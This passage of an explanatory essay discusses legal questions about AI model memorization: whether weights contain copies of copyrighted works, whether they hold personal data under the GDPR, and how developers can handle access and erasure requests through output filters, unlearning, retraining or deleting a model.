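The best argument against the test is that whether a file contains a copy should depend on the file, not on who is trying to extract it. If a company adds a filter that stops its chatbot from reciting *Harry Potter*, extraction becomes difficult for users, but the weights are unchanged, and anyone who obtained them could still extract the book. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Cooper and colleagues could extract far more of *Beloved* with longer prefixes, so the same weights could pass or fail depending on what the court considers a reasonable prompt.

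This objection seems right about filters, but it doesn't provide a better test. Courts have to draw a line somewhere, because almost any model can finish a sentence from a work if the prompt contains enough of that work. They could reduce the problem by having experts test the weights without filters, use prompts of a fixed length, and run the same test on similar works that the model never trained on.

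*Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes the narrower rule that a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. This would protect developers from liability for text that only a researcher could extract. A publisher of open weights might also escape liability for a book that its own chatbot never outputs, even though others could download the weights and extract the book.

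### Do weights contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, even storing the model requires a legal basis, and people may have rights over the information it contains.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens and learns mathematical relationships between them, and that these fragments carry no information about any individual. It thought extraction attacks did not change this, because they may take disproportionate effort. On this view, people can demand access to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, or the deletion of personal data in them, but have no such rights over the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that its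 developer had trained unlawfully.

The argument about fragments would also imply that a text file cannot contain personal data, because a single byte reveals nothing about anyone. Yet a sequence of bytes can spell out a home address. In experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, models learned the phone numbers and email addresses of invented people, which they could hardly have inferred from general knowledge of the language. It is more reasonable to ask whether extraction takes disproportionate effort, but the answer depends on the model and the piece of data.

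The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national authorities, took roughly this position in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It accepted that a model may contain no separate records, but said that the parameters may still retain personal data in mathematical form. An authority should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting training data about individuals from it and of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. The authority has to consider every means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

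Developers who claim that a model is anonymous have to document the claim, for example with the results of tests in which they attacked the model. They don't have to find the parameters that hold anyone's data, but failing to find them is no defence. Attack tests can still miss rare leaks. If a chatbot gave out a private number once in a million relevant conversations, a developer who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 99 percent chance of never seeing it, although it would appear about ten times in 10 million such conversations.

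France's data protection authority, the CNIL, followed the Board's approach in its July 2025 guidance, which advises developers to test whether people can extract personal data from their models. Two months later, in a case unrelated to AI, the Court of Justice held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. Whether a model's weights count as personal data might therefore depend partly on who holds them.

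### Access and erasure without an address

The GDPR lets people request a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data erased. A model's developer can search for a person's name in users' accounts and conversations and in any training documents it has kept, but not in the model's weights.

The developer can ask the model questions about the person and report the answers. But the answers may omit details the model has stored, and they may include false ones. In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation, filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. The weights may not have contained a wrong date to correct, because a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can still produce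 a plausible one, and a different one the next time.

Developers have four main options when someone asks for erasure:

| Measure | What it changes | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering outputs | What users see | Everything in the weights |
| Unlearning | The weights | Information that the model suppresses and an attacker may recover |
| Deleting documents from the training data | Future models | Everything in the current model |
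| Retraining without the documents | The whole model | The same information, if other documents state or imply it |

Filters are the easiest of these to implement, and they also work on invented claims, which have no source document to delete. But they can be crude. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements about him. Such a filter also affects everyone else with the same name.

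In its February 2025 guidance on people's rights, the CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, provided the developer can show they work. It prefers that developers use general rules to stop the model from outputting personal data, rather than a list of blocked names. This is a practical compromise, but it treats preventing disclosure as a substitute for erasing the data. It also offers little protection once a developer has published the weights, because others can run the model without the filter.

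Copyright owners may be less willing to accept such a substitute. A filter would stop Suno from playing "Daddy Cool" to its users but leave the copy in the model, which the Munich court prohibited separately. If the court's reasoning is upheld on appeal, Suno would have to retrain the model without the song, find a reliable way to unlearn it, stop storing the model in Germany or obtain a licence.

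Regulators can also order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. The European Data Protection Board lists deletion of the model among the measures authorities can take against unlawful training. Deleting a model doesn't require anyone to locate the data, but it destroys everything else the model has learned, so authorities would have to consider whether the order is proportionate.
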